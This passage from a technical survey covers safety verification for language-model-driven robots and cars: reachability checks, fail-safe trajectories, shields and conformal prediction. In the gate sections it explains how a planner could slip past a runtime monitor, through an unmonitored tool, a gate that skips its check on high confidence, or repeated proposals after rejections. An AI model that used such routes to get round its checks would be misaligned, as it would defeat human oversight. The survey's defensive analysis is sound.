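Like other reachability tools, SanDRA computes sets that are larger than the exact ones. Overestimating where other vehicles could go is cautious, but overestimating where the car itself can go may make an unsafe manoeuvre look safe, because the set may contain only positions that the real car can't reach. If SanDRA rejects a manoeuvre because even the enlarged set is empty, this proves that the car can't carry it out safely under the chosen prediction.

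This is possible because SanDRA models the car as a point that can brake at 6 m/s² and accelerate sideways at 4 m/s² at the same time. Together these require 7.2 m/s² of grip from the tyres. On a road that provides only 6 m/s², the point could pass through a gap that the car could not. A motion planner can show that the set contains a drivable trajectory by finding one, as it did at the intersection.

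The limited horizon creates a more serious problem. In the example with the 10-metre gap, "decelerate" still has room after 1.6 seconds, the horizon of SanDRA's set-based check in the simulations. Suppose the car ahead brakes at 12 m/s² and the car behind brakes at its full 6 m/s² from the same instant. After 1.6 seconds, they are 2.3 metres apart and the car behind is still travelling at 10.4 m/s. It hits the other car a quarter of a second later, at about 9 m/s (32 km/h). The check was correct for the time it covered, but it accepted a situation in which no braking could prevent a crash. The safe-distance rule would have rejected this case because it requires a gap of 24⅔ metres.

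### A way out before every move

As in the warehouse, the solution to both problems is to begin a movement only once the car has a safe way to end it. In *Fail-Safe Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, Magdici and Althoff kept an emergency manoeuvre ready that could stop the car without a collision. SanDRA relies on a later version from Pek and Althoff's *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*.

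Their method accepts a trajectory from any planner and looks for the last point on it from which the car can still escape. From that point, it plans a fail-safe trajectory, which may brake, swerve or do both. This trajectory must avoid every position that other vehicles could legally reach and end in an invariably safe state, from which the car can remain safe indefinitely. The car may then drive the first part of the planner's trajectory, with the fail-safe trajectory attached to its end. While the car drives, the program repeats the calculation with new measurements and usually replaces the fail-safe trajectory before the car needs it.

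A state is invariably safe if a collision-free trajectory leads from it to another invariably safe state. Because this definition is recursive, Pek and Althoff, in *Efficient Computation of Invariably Safe States for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, begin with a base case in which the car is standing still behind a stopped vehicle in its lane. They then work backwards in time to find the states from which a car can reach that position without a collision.

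Computing all of these states takes too long in traffic, so the program uses two simple tests. A state counts as safe if the car keeps the safe distance, or if it has enough room to swerve into a neighbouring lane and keep a safe distance there. At 20 metres per second, with SanDRA's sideways limit of 4 m/s², a lane 3.5 metres wide and 0.3 seconds for the steering to react, the car needs a gap of about 16 metres to swerve, compared with 24⅔ metres to brake. The tests miss some safe states, such as those where the car would have to brake and steer together, but they never classify an unsafe state as safe.

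The proof that the car stays safe is by induction over planning cycles. The car starts at a standstill, and its fail-safe trajectory is to remain there. Suppose that in some cycle it is following a trajectory that ends in a verified escape. If the program can verify a new trajectory that also ends in an escape, the car switches to it. Otherwise, the car continues on the old trajectory, including its escape. In either case, the car is still safe in the next cycle, and so in every later one.

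This argument doesn't assume that a non-empty reachable set contains a drivable trajectory. If SanDRA accepts a manoeuvre that the car can't perform, the motion planner fails to produce a verifiable trajectory and the car uses its escape. The mistake delays the car but doesn't cause a collision. The same applies if the language model outputs nonsense or nothing. As in the Simplex design, safety depends on the verified fallback and the switch.

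Pek and Althoff tested this independence on a BMW 7-series with a malicious planner, which chose random target speeds and swerved from side to side. The car accelerated to about 10 metres per second towards a foam dummy vehicle, and the fail-safe trajectory stopped it just short of the dummy. They ran 127 driving experiments in all, and the checks took 13 to 26 milliseconds in the three they describe. Pek, Koschi and Althoff conclude that the ordinary planner doesn't need certification, so its developers can change it freely. They also propose storing the current fail-safe trajectory in a redundant memory, so the car can still follow it if the computer fails.

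Pek and Althoff applied the method to recordings of a human driver on a 17-kilometre route near Munich to see how often it would interfere in normal traffic. On the drive with the most interventions, the method could not verify the driver's current course in 101 of 6,157 checks, or 1.64%. Nearly half of these interventions were justified, most often because the driver was following another vehicle too closely. Many of the unjustified ones arose because the prediction didn't yet include right-of-way rules. The longest would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by 30%.

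The number of interventions also depends on how gentle the fail-safe trajectory should be. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) explains that a comfortable stop takes longer, so the program has to predict further ahead, which enlarges the regions that other vehicles might occupy. The program then rejects more trajectories. As a compromise, the paper uses a deceleration of 4 m/s².

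### Results on recorded and simulated roads

Lin and colleagues first tested SanDRA on 800 scenes from MONA, a dataset of traffic recorded in Munich. Averaged over three driving styles, at least one of GPT-4o's three proposals passed the check in 99.8% of cases, and SanDRA used the fail-safe trajectory in the rest. However, the test was easy because the check covered only the next second and used the recorded movements of the other vehicles instead of set-based prediction. The team also left out the traffic rules, because many of the human drivers in the recordings had broken them.

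The first proposal alone passed in about 90% of cases. After training on recorded motorway traffic, both GPT-4o and the smaller open model Qwen3-8B exceeded 99%. This may not reflect much skill, since 98.7% of the cars in the training data stayed in their lane and more than half kept their speed. A planner that always answered "keep speed, follow lane" might also do well, but the paper doesn't include that comparison.

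In the second test, SanDRA drove in the simulator Highway-env, where its actions affected what happened next. The test compared it with DiLu, a planner in which a language model drives using stored experiences and reflection on its mistakes. Each planner drove in three settings, with ten random starting situations per setting and three repeats of each. Each run lasted six seconds, or 30 steps.

| Planner | Collision-free, 4 lanes, lighter traffic | Collision-free, 4 lanes, dense | Collision-free, 5 lanes, dense | Fail-safe steps |
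|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 93.3% | 53.3% | 76.7% | – |
| SanDRA, most-likely prediction, no rules | 83.3% | 73.3% | 83.3% | 6.5% to 7.3% |
| SanDRA, most-likely prediction, with rules | 100% | 96.7% | 100% | 25.0% to 26.1% |
| SanDRA, set-based prediction, no rules | 100% | 100% | 100% | 3.8% to 7.9% |
| SanDRA, set-based prediction, with rules | 100% | 100% | 100% | 25.8% to 26.9% |

With set-based prediction, SanDRA had no collisions in 90 runs, with or without traffic rules. With most-likely prediction and no rules, it crashed in 8 of 30 runs in dense four-lane traffic, because the other cars didn't keep to their predicted speeds. In lighter traffic, this version crashed five times and DiLu twice, although a difference this small could be chance. Formally checking a plan against a wrong prediction may therefore be no better than not checking it at all.

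Set-based prediction caused hardly any extra emergency braking when the rules were left out. This may be partly because it covered only the next 1.6 seconds, while the most-likely version covered 3 seconds. The experiment changed the type of prediction and the horizon together, so it can't separate their effects.

Adding the traffic rules had a clear cost. With set-based prediction, the share of fail-safe steps rose to about 26%, and the car covered less ground:

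| Setting | Distance without rules | Distance with rules | Steps without collision or broken rule, without rules | The same, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 lanes, lighter traffic | 113.6 m | 85.6 m | 16.5 of 30 | 20.8 of 30 |
| 4 lanes, dense | 88.6 m | 70.1 m | 14.1 of 30 | 20.9 of 30 |
| 5 lanes, dense | 86.4 m | 72.2 m | 13.1 of 30 | 20.2 of 30 |

This drawback is partly due to the simulator, which usually places the car too close to the one in front, so SanDRA must brake for the first steps to restore a legal distance. This braking takes up much of a six-second run, and the drawback would probably be smaller on a longer journey. Even with the rules in the check, the car broke at least one of them in about nine of 30 steps. The rules can only make the program reject actions, and the car must still act when no legal action remains.

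### What "provably safe" depends on

The collision-free runs are a test result and don't follow from the induction proof. The proof assumes that the car starts at a standstill or with a verified escape, but most of the simulated runs started with the car already too close to another vehicle. The simulator also had no emergency manoeuvres, so Lin and colleagues used its ordinary "slower" action with stronger braking instead of a computed fail-safe trajectory. Nobody verified that this would end in an invariably safe state. The runs covered only 30 different starting situations, so a true crash rate of almost 10% would still be compatible with the result at 95% confidence.

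With proper fail-safe trajectories, the proof would apply to SanDRA, but only under assumptions about the rest of the car and the road. One is that the sensors detect every vehicle as soon as it comes into view and measure it within known error bounds. For areas the sensors can't see, Pek and Althoff place imaginary obstacles at the edge of the visible region, so that the car can always stop within the distance it can see. This doesn't help when the detector misses a vehicle in plain view. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a study looking at new algorithm*, which collects comments on a 2020 version of the method, the safety engineer John McDermid notes that the planner and the checker would probably use the same sensors. An error in the sensor data would then affect both.

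The proof also assumes that other road users obey the rules built into the prediction. Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020), in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, therefore call their guarantee "legal safety". If a vehicle breaks a rule, the program drops that assumption for that vehicle and enlarges the vehicle's predicted region. But the automated car's current escape was planned under the old assumption and may no longer work. A driver who cuts in and brakes can still cause a crash, for which the automated car would not be legally responsible. Ron Chrisley, a cognitive scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre, objects that people often break traffic rules in predictable ways, so a system that allowed for this could prevent some of these collisions.

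Weakening the assumption would make the car more hesitant, and some critics already consider the method too cautious. McDermid points to an example in the 2020 paper where the car would be on its fail-safe path more than half of the time. In the recorded drives near Munich, it was below 2%, so the time spent on the fail-safe path varies with the traffic and the road.

Finally, the car has to be able to brake and steer as well as the calculation assumes. SanDRA's experiments used a fixed braking limit of 6 m/s², which a car can't achieve on ice. The language model's prompt includes the weather, but a cautious proposal from the model can't correct a safe distance that the verifier calculated for a dry road. All of SanDRA's own tests used recordings or simulation, and the team plans to use a research vehicle in future work.

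### What the language model adds

GPT-4o took 5.56 seconds on average to answer, while the safety check took 0.033 seconds. At 20 metres per second, a car travels 111 metres during the answer and less than one metre during the check. The simulated planner could make five decisions per second only because the simulator paused for each answer. On a real road, GPT-4o would have answered about once in a six-second run. A small version of Qwen3 on a local computer took 0.67 seconds, in which the car would travel 13 metres.

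Lin and colleagues also timed a check of all twelve pairs without a language model. It took longer than checking three proposals but less time than the model needed to generate them. The car could therefore have had a full list of acceptable options before GPT-4o suggested any. The team takes this as a reason to make the models faster. But since safety comes from the check and the fail-safe trajectory, the model is useful only if it improves the choice among acceptable manoeuvres.

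There is little evidence of that so far. Across the tests on recorded traffic, the model's first choice matched what the human driver had done in about 40% of cases. When the human changed lanes, the model's first choice almost never matched. A human driver's choice isn't the only sensible one, so a mismatch need not be a mistake. But the paper doesn't compare the model with a simple rule, such as keeping lane and speed when safe and slowing down otherwise. Nearly everything in the prompt comes from numbers that a conventional planner can use directly.

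The clearest exception is the passenger's request. When GPT-4o was instructed to drive cautiously, its first proposal passed the check more often than with the other styles, and its choices came closest to those of the human drivers. Lin and colleagues plan to add camera images, which could also make a language model more useful. For example, it might recognise that a child is about to run after a ball when positions and speeds alone give no warning.

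Given these timings, it may be better for the program to check all twelve pairs first and offer the model only those that pass. The model would then not use any of its three proposals on manoeuvres that there is no room for. Traffic moves while the model answers, so the program would have to check the chosen manoeuvre again before the car carries it out.

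## Sets of permitted actions: robot shields and guarantees that survive a change of model

SanDRA checks manoeuvres during the drive, whereas a shield relies on calculations made before the robot starts work. A program calculates which actions are safe in every state of a model of the robot and its surroundings, and stores the result. During the task, the planner may choose any of the permitted actions. The calculation doesn't involve the planner, so in principle the guarantee still holds when someone replaces the language model.

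### A drone, a building and the wind

Engineers compute a shield by treating the task as a game. The robot picks an action, the environment picks any outcome that the model allows, and the robot loses if it ever reaches an unsafe state. A robot that can win against the worst possible environment is also safe in an ordinary one. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) explains the method with a delivery drone in gusty wind.

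The drone flies over a grid with columns 1 to 5 from west to east and rows A to D from south to north. A building fills cells 5A, 5B and 5C. The drone can't hover, so at each tick it flies one cell north or one cell east. A gust may turn either move into a diagonal one to the northeast. In row D the drone is past the building and out of danger.

The program works backwards from the building:

1. It marks the three building cells as unsafe.
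2. It marks every cell where both actions could end in a marked cell. From 4A, flying north could end in 5B, and flying east always ends in 5A or 5B. From 4B, either action could end in 5C. The program marks 4A and 4B. It leaves 4C unmarked, because flying north from there leads to 4D or 5D.
3. It repeats the search with the new marks. From 3A, either action could end in 4B, so it marks 3A.
4. Another round finds nothing new, because flying north from 2A leads to 2B or 3B, and both are unmarked. The program stops.

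The unmarked cells are called the winning region, W. In a cell s of this region, the shield permits

{a : every possible outcome of action a in s lies in W}

| Row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | north, east | north, east | north, east | north | building |
| B | north, east | north, east | north | marked in step 2 | building |
| A | north, east | north | marked in step 3 | marked in step 2 | building |

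Every cell in the winning region has at least one permitted action, so a drone that starts there always has a safe move. In 2A, the shield forbids flying east, even though the drone can't hit the building on that move or the next. A monitor that checked two moves ahead would allow it, and two gusts could then carry the drone from 3A through 4B into 5C.

### Traffic lights, water tanks and the first shields

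Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015), in *Shield Synthesis*, invented shields for hardware that is too complex to verify. One example is a traffic-light controller where a highway crosses a farm road. The real controller may have car sensors, timers and links to other crossings, but the shield only has to enforce three rules. The two roads never have green together, both have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both have red for a moment before green passes from one to the other. The shield doesn't change the controller's output until a violation would otherwise become unavoidable. Since it doesn't depend on how the controller works, the same shield fits any controller for that crossing.

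*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to agents that learn by trial and error. The shield either gives the agent a list of safe actions or corrects its choice afterwards. If the agent ranks several actions, the shield takes the highest-ranked safe one.

In one experiment, the agent controls the inflow of a 100-litre water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. Each new valve setting must last at least three seconds to reduce wear. Up to 2 litres can flow in per second, so opening the valve at 94 litres could fill the tank before the agent may close it again. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. This limit follows from solving a game with 602 states, which took less than a second, and nobody had to write it into the rules.

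The model behind a shield can be coarse, but it has to allow everything the real environment can do. If a gust from the west pushed the drone two cells at once, the table above would no longer protect it. Alshiekh and colleagues build this limit into the game, which the shield wins as soon as the environment does something the model excludes.

### A shield for a four-legged robot

*SafeTap* (Rodríguez and Sánchez, 2026) places a shield between a language model and a simulated four-legged robot. Either a person or a planning model gives commands such as "Trot slowly and turn left". A separate translation model turns each command into a 17-bit action that encodes which feet are on the ground now and next, the gait, one of 16 speed levels, and whether to turn, crouch or jump. Another 20 bits describe the surroundings, including terrain, slope, obstacles, wind and battery level. Claude Sonnet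 4.5 handles all the language tasks.

The specification compares numbers directly, so engineers can write "speed ≤ 3" without spelling out the bits. Typical rules are:

| Rule | Formula |
|---|---|
| Go slowly on slippery ground | G(terrain = slippery → speed ≤ 3) |
| Never gallop on a steep slope | G(slope > 8 → gait ≠ gallop) |
| Never jump on a nearly empty battery | G(battery < 2 → jump = 0) |
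| Return to walking after a disturbance | G(disturbance = 1 → F gait = walk) |

A simple check of the current action is enough to enforce the top three rules. Shields become useful for rules that depend on earlier steps, such as forcing a stop if the robot slips for several steps in a row. The rule about disturbances has no deadline, so it isn't a safety property.

Rodríguez and Sánchez compute the shield before the robot starts, but they don't report how long this takes. At each step, the shield looks up the combination of its current state, the sensor readings and the proposed action. If the action is unsafe, a precomputed function supplies a safe one so that the robot keeps moving, whereas RoboGuard only rejects a bad plan.

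The tests covered four versions of the robot, from a light indoor model to one for rough terrain. Each completed 120 scenarios of 1,000 steps, or 20 seconds of simulated time, in every setting:

| Source of the commands | Violations without the shield | With the shield |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 495 | 0 |
| Planning model | 560 | 0 |
| Planning model that also receives explanations of corrections | 356 | 0 |

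Without the shield, the robot broke a rule about once per scenario. The zero violations with the shield follow from the design, as they did for Safety Chip, because the simulator supplied exact readings and never changed the slope by more than two levels per step, as the specification assumes. The planning model's behavior is more informative. It gave more aggressive commands than the person did. In longer runs, the explanations cut its repeated unsafe proposals by 59% but didn't eliminate them, so the shield was still necessary.

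The team also tried commands that make little sense for a robot, such as "Show us how nervous you are". The shield intervened at a rate of about 7%, and the average speed fell by 35%, from 10.95 to 7.08. Rodríguez and Sánchez didn't measure completed tasks, so this loss of speed is the best available indication of how much the shield reduces performance.

The intervention rate looks high. If it refers to control steps, the shield changed about 11,000 actions in 160 scenarios, while the unshielded robot committed only 123 violations in the same number of scenarios. Some corrections come early by design, and a planner that keeps proposing the same unsafe action needs correcting at every step. The type of shield may also raise the rate. *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* (2024), by Rodríguez, Sánchez and colleagues, distinguishes shields built around one safe controller from shields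 built from the whole winning region. A single-controller shield overrides some safe proposals because they differ in kind from the controller's own choice. Using the whole winning region avoids many of these corrections but takes longer to compute. SafeTap's software produces a single controller, so some of its interventions were probably unnecessary.

The shield took 0.095 of the 20 milliseconds available per step. The paper reports 3.6 milliseconds for the translation model, which is hard to believe for a model of this size, given that GPT-4o took more than five seconds to answer in the SanDRA tests. On a real robot, one command would probably have to cover many control steps.

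### What the model of the world leaves out

Rodríguez and Sánchez decided against synthesising a complete controller for the robot's legs because no small model captures the shape of the ground, the forces on the feet and the errors of perception. The shield relies on a small model too, which limits what it can guarantee. It ensures that the speed stays at 3 or below whenever the terrain reading is "slippery", but not that the robot stays on its feet at that speed or that the sensor recognises ice. The paper reports an average of 26 instability events per robot version without the shield but gives no figure with it, so the tests don't show whether the shield prevented falls. All the tests were run in simulation, and the move to a physical robot is still under way.

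A richer model would help, but every additional bit doubles the number of possible combinations at each step. With 17 bits for the action and 20 for the surroundings, there are already 2³⁷, or about 137 billion. The software avoids listing them all by grouping values that make the same conditions true, such as the speeds 0 to 3. Even so, the worst-case time for synthesis is doubly exponential in the length of the specification. For example, the doubly exponential function 2^(2ⁿ) is 16 for n = 2, 65,536 for n = 4 and more than 10¹⁹ for n = 6.

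Typical cases are much easier than the worst case, and Könighofer and colleagues report shields for models with billions of states. They recommend leaving out of the model whatever is irrelevant to safety, such as the air temperature or the drone's destination. But someone has to decide what is irrelevant, and the proof doesn't cover that decision. For example, air temperature doesn't affect where the buildings are, but it could still matter to safety because cold air may drain the drone's battery.

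For some tasks, no action is safe against every possible outcome. Designers can then assign probabilities to the outcomes and let the shield permit actions whose risk stays below a threshold. In one of Könighofer and colleagues' simulations, each cell had a 5% chance of a gust that displaced the drone. With a threshold of zero, the drone learned to fly around the buildings. With a threshold of 3% or 5% over 20 steps, it took a shorter route between them and earned a higher reward.

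Such a threshold doesn't limit the risk of the whole flight. Suppose a risky action causes a crash 10% of the time, a cautious one never does, and the limit is 10% over four steps. The shield permits the risky action if the drone could be cautious from then on. The drone always has that option, so it may take the risky action at all four steps, for a total crash risk of 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%.

### Ten tries at five per cent

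Risk can also build up within a single decision if the planner is allowed to try again after a rejection. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) analyses this problem for any kind of planner, including language models.

Imagine a warehouse with ten aisles and a person in each of them. Every aisle has its own motion sensor, which overlooks a person 5% of the time. The planner proposes an aisle, the gate consults that aisle's sensor, and after a rejection the planner proposes the next one. Each test is wrong only 5% of the time, but the robot enters an occupied aisle as soon as any of the tests fails. For k independent tests with an error rate α, the probability is

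1 − (1 − α)ᵏ

| Tries | Chance of admitting an unsafe action at α = 5% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 50 | 92% |

A planner can cause this without being malicious, just by continuing to propose actions, as language-model planners normally do. LEASH works this way, since its action gate requests another proposal after each rejection and its learned scores are sometimes wrong.

The table assumes that every proposal is unsafe and that the tests fail independently. Ten tries carry the same risk as one if all the tests fail together, for instance because of a power cut, but the risk rises to 50% if no two tests ever fail together. An engineer therefore can't tell how safe the gate is from the error rate of a single test alone.

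### Certifying the whole set at once

Wan and colleagues solve this by having the gate compute the complete set of actions it would permit before it checks any proposal. The engineers count the set as wrong if it contains even one unsafe action, including any action after which the fallback controller might no longer work. If the set is wrong at most 5% of the time, the chance of an unsafe action in that decision remains at most 5%, however many proposals the planner makes.

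To certify all ten aisles together at 5%, the engineers could reduce each sensor's error rate to 0.5%, since the chance that at least one of the ten errs is then at most 5%. With the same sensors, this requires a more sensitive setting, which will also close more empty aisles.

The paper's main theorem shows that no weaker condition is enough. For a single decision, it considers the worst possible planner, which may know the true state of the world and every measurement error. The probability that the robot carries out an unsafe proposal from this planner equals the probability that the permitted set contains an unsafe action. This is because the robot only carries out proposals from the set, so it can carry out an unsafe one only if the set contains an unsafe action. Whenever the set does contain one, this planner can find and propose it.

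For a run of T steps, the theorem gives an upper bound:

P(violation) ≤ α₁ + α₂ + … + α_T + η

Each α is the probability that the permitted set is wrong at that step. The remaining term, η, is the design-time risk, which includes the chance that a verified fallback controller fails. The formula has no term for the planner, so the planner's owner can retrain or replace it mid-run without changing the bound. A worse planner only triggers the fallback more often and finishes fewer tasks.

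But the sum grows quickly. At 50 steps per second, as in SafeTap, a risk of one in 100,000 per step adds up to 1% in 20 seconds. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend allowing a chance of error only in the estimate of the robot's state. At each step, the estimator supplies a set of states that should include the true one, and the gate permits only actions that are safe in all of them. If the set contains 2A and 2B, the drone may fly north but not east. When the gate finds these actions by exact calculation, it adds no further risk. The bound then becomes Γ + η, where Γ is the probability that the estimate misses the true state at any time during the run.

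To calculate Γ correctly, the robot needs all its estimates to be right at the same time. If it estimates 13 independent quantities, each with a 95% interval, all 13 intervals contain the true values only 51% of the time. Raising that to 95% requires making each interval about 50% wider. The intervals must also hold for any planner. Engineers who use conformal prediction often calibrate them on one planner's runs, but those intervals may not hold for another planner, which may take the robot into different situations.

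### No way around the gate

The robot carries out a proposal if it is in the permitted set and switches to the fallback otherwise. The theorem requires that the planner's commands reach the motors only through this gate. If the planner can sometimes send commands directly, the bound no longer applies, however good the gate is. For a software agent, one unmonitored tool that can run arbitrary commands would be enough to invalidate the bound.

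The planner must also be unable to enlarge the permitted set. It may suggest a shortlist, provided that the gate uses it only to remove actions from its own set. But a gate that skips its check when the planner reports high confidence lets the planner bypass the check. C-TRAIL's trust score, which rises when the language model's answers agree, would create this problem if it decided which actions to permit. RoboGuard is better protected because the model that writes its formulas never sees the user's instructions.

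Wan and colleagues tested none of this in experiments. Their theorem also assumes that the safe actions in each state can be worked out, and shield synthesis is one way to do so. They treat shields and the Simplex architecture as special cases of their theory. For SafeTap, with exact readings and an exact table, only η remains in the bound. Rodríguez and Sánchez don't estimate η, which covers everything the 37 bits leave out. The guarantee would still hold if a newer model replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it would still apply only to the same simplified robot.

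### Soup or solvent

A gate can only use what the sensors detect. Suppose a kitchen robot holds an unlabelled can that contains either soup, which is safe to heat, or solvent, which is dangerous to heat. If the two cases look identical to the camera, the gate must permit heating equally often in both. A gate that reliably blocks heating solvent, permitting it at most 1% of the time, will therefore permit heating soup at most 1% of the time, which is too rarely to be useful.

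Wan and colleagues prove a general version of this:

α + β + δ ≥ 1

In the example, α is the probability that the gate permits heating when the can holds solvent, and β is the probability that it refuses when the can holds soup. The distance δ measures how well the sensors separate the two cases. It is the largest difference between the probabilities of any sensor result in the two cases, so it is 0 for identical cans and 1 for cans the sensors can always tell apart. Suppose the camera reads a label on 70% of soup cans and never on solvent cans. Then δ is 0.7, and a gate with α = 1% can permit heating soup at most 71% of the time.

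The robot may be able to increase δ, for example by turning the can to look for a label. But repeating a measurement doesn't help if the measurement can't detect the relevant difference. *Observation Design for Certified Control Authority* (2026), a companion paper, shows that partial information may not be enough either. For example, whether a forklift tips over can depend on both the weight of its load and the height of the load's centre of gravity. A scale can measure the weight more and more precisely, but the gate can never certify a sharp turn if nothing limits the possible height.

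Shields face the same problem when the robot is unsure of its state. One approach tracks every state the robot could be in. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) describes how to update this set after each action and observation, based on which transitions and readings are possible, regardless of how likely they are. The game is then played on sets of states, and the number of sets grows exponentially with the number of states. *Ensuring Logic in the Fog* (2026) reports the same difficulty for more general temporal-logic goals.

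*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) tested such a shield on models of several systems. In one, a taxiing aircraft uses a camera to follow the centre line of a runway. The model has only 16 states, but the camera's software makes so many different errors that the winning region was empty. In a 344-state grid world where a robot has to refuel, the program found too many reachable sets to finish the calculation.

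Scarbro and Mangal therefore use probabilities. They measure how often the perception software confuses one state with another, and use the amount of data to calculate a range for each error rate. Their shield permits an action only if it is safe with at least a chosen probability for all error rates within these ranges. This gives a guarantee in cases where the set-based shield gives none, but the guarantee weakens with every step. At 95% per step, the guaranteed probability of staying safe for 20 steps is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, although the system may be much safer in practice. The version with a full guarantee was also too slow for the two larger models they tested, which had 82 and 344 states.

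A robot with poor sensors can still be safe despite the limit on gates. The kitchen's owner can keep solvents out of the building, so the dangerous case never arises. The robot can choose an action that is safe whichever of the two cans it has, such as putting the can on a shelf. If no such action is useful, it can switch to its fallback, which in a kitchen might be to stop and ask a person what is in the can.

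## Statistical guarantees: robots that ask for help when unsure

A kitchen robot that asks a person about every can is safe but saves little work. It should ask only when it would otherwise be likely to choose wrongly. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, turns a language model's raw confidence into a rule for when to ask, with an error rate that the engineers choose in advance. It needs only a few hundred example tasks with known answers, not a proof about the model or a description of everything that could happen in the kitchen. The guarantee holds on average over tasks like those examples, and it can fail when the tasks, or even the model's settings, change.

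### The 341st smallest score

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) brought conformal prediction to language-model planners with a system called KnowNo. For example, a user might say "place the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. The language model writes four possible next steps, labeled A to D, and a program adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The program then prompts the model to choose the correct letter and records the probability of each letter. Comparing single letters avoids a bias against long sentences, which get lower probabilities because they contain more words.

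Raw probabilities like these have no fixed relation to how often the model is right, which was also the weakness of C-TRAIL's trust score. The engineers therefore collect calibration tasks, 400 in the experiments, and mark the correct option in each. A task's score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct option, so a high score means that the model did badly. The engineers put the scores in ascending order. For an error target of 15%, the threshold is the score at position

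(400 + 1) · (1 − 0.15) = 340.85, rounded up to 341

If the 341st score is 0.82, the robot keeps every option whose probability is at least 0.18. If the plastic bowl has a probability of 0.70 and the metal one 0.22, the robot keeps both and asks the person to choose. If the plastic bowl has a probability of 0.93, no other option can reach 0.18, so the robot acts without asking.

The proof relies on ranks. If a new task comes from the same source as the 400 calibration tasks, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 401 scores. The chance that it is no higher than the 341st calibration score is therefore at least 341/401, or just over 85%, and the correct option survives in exactly those cases. The guarantee holds even with a bad model, which leads to a lower cut-off, so more options survive and the robot asks for help more often.

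### What the 85% covers

The method guarantees that the remaining options include the correct one at least 85% of the time, averaged over new tasks drawn the same way as the calibration tasks. If the person always answers correctly, the robot then chooses correctly in at least 85% of tasks.

This average also covers the different calibration sets that could have been drawn. With 400 tasks, about one set in a hundred would give a true rate below 81%. Ren and colleagues calibrate more strictly to be 99% sure of reaching the target with the set they have. By their formula, an 85% target then requires the 357th score instead of the 341st.

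The guarantee applies to the success rate across all tasks, not to each kind of situation separately. Suppose one task in ten involves a metal bowl near a microwave. A robot that gets 4% of those tasks right and 94% of all others still meets the target, because its overall success rate is 0.1 · 0.04 + 0.9 · 0.94 = 0.85, or 85%. The guarantee also doesn't measure physical harm, since fetching the wrong drink and microwaving metal each count as one error.

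The errors take two forms. If several options remain but the correct one is missing, the person stops the robot, which is usually harmless. If only one option remains and it is wrong, the robot carries it out without asking anyone.

### From single steps to whole plans

If each step had a 15% error rate and the errors were independent, a ten-step plan would be entirely correct only about 20% of the time (0.85¹⁰). Engineers could lower the allowed error rate to 1.5% per step, but the robot would then ask for help far more often. The steps of one task are also not independent examples, because each action changes what the robot sees next.

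KnowNo therefore calibrates on whole tasks. If the correct steps of a calibration task had probabilities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.8, the program uses the lowest, 0.3, and the task's score is 0.7. The threshold is again the 341st of 400 scores, and the robot applies it at every step. The robot keeps all the correct steps exactly when it keeps the least probable one, so the 85% guarantee now covers the entire plan. Dantas and colleagues note that the guarantees of most runtime monitors cover only single steps or short horizons. The disadvantage of KnowNo's method is that the probability cut-off has to be low enough for the hardest step, and the robot uses it on the easy steps too.

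Calibrating on individual steps can produce a robot that never asks for help. In *ENCP*, Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra (2026) studied robots that follow spoken-style directions through buildings. Under one common scoring rule, the correct action scores zero whenever it is the model's first choice. With an error target of 30%, the threshold therefore falls to zero if the first choice is correct in slightly more than 70% of the calibration steps. The first choice is then the only candidate left, so the robot never asks. This happened with two of the four navigation models. ENCP instead gives each route a single score, taken from its worst step. In 300 random splits of the same pool of routes, the average share of routes whose candidates included the correct action at every step was within 0.2 percentage points of the target.

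### How often the robots asked

Ren and colleagues ran KnowNo with PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023. A robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, only some of which appeared in the prompt. A mobile robot in an office kitchen put objects away or threw them out, and some of its instructions were ambiguous. The team compared KnowNo with a simpler method that added options in order of raw confidence until their combined confidence reached a fixed threshold. They tuned the threshold so that both methods produced correct plans at the same rate.

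| Task | Method | Target | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food | KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps, 92% of runs |
| Sorting food | Simpler method | – | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps, every run |
| Sorting food | Never asks | – | 41% | 38% | none |
| Kitchen | KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% of runs |
| Kitchen | Simpler method | – | 87% | 75% | 81% of runs |
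| Kitchen | Never asks | – | 62% | 51% | none |

KnowNo met its targets for correct plans, but in the kitchen it completed only 76% of tasks. The guarantee assumes that the robot can carry out whatever it chooses, that the text given to the model describes the objects correctly, and that the person answers the robot's questions correctly. If the person answered one question in twenty wrongly, the kitchen robot's success rate could fall by about three more percentage points.

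When the team replaced PaLM 2 with GPT-3.5, which was biased toward the letters D and E, 87% of plans were still correct, but the help rate rose from 67% to 86%. The guarantee can therefore hold after a change of model if the engineers recalibrate. Marking 400 multi-step tasks took the team about four hours.

### Letting logic do part of the planning

A person who has to answer a question in nine runs out of ten might as well control the robot directly. Wang, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Temporal Logic Planning using Large Language Models*, reduce the number of questions by giving the language model smaller problems. In their system, HERACLEs, a person writes the mission in temporal logic but describes each sub-task in plain English. A mission might be

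F pen ∧ (¬pen U (drink ∨ apple))

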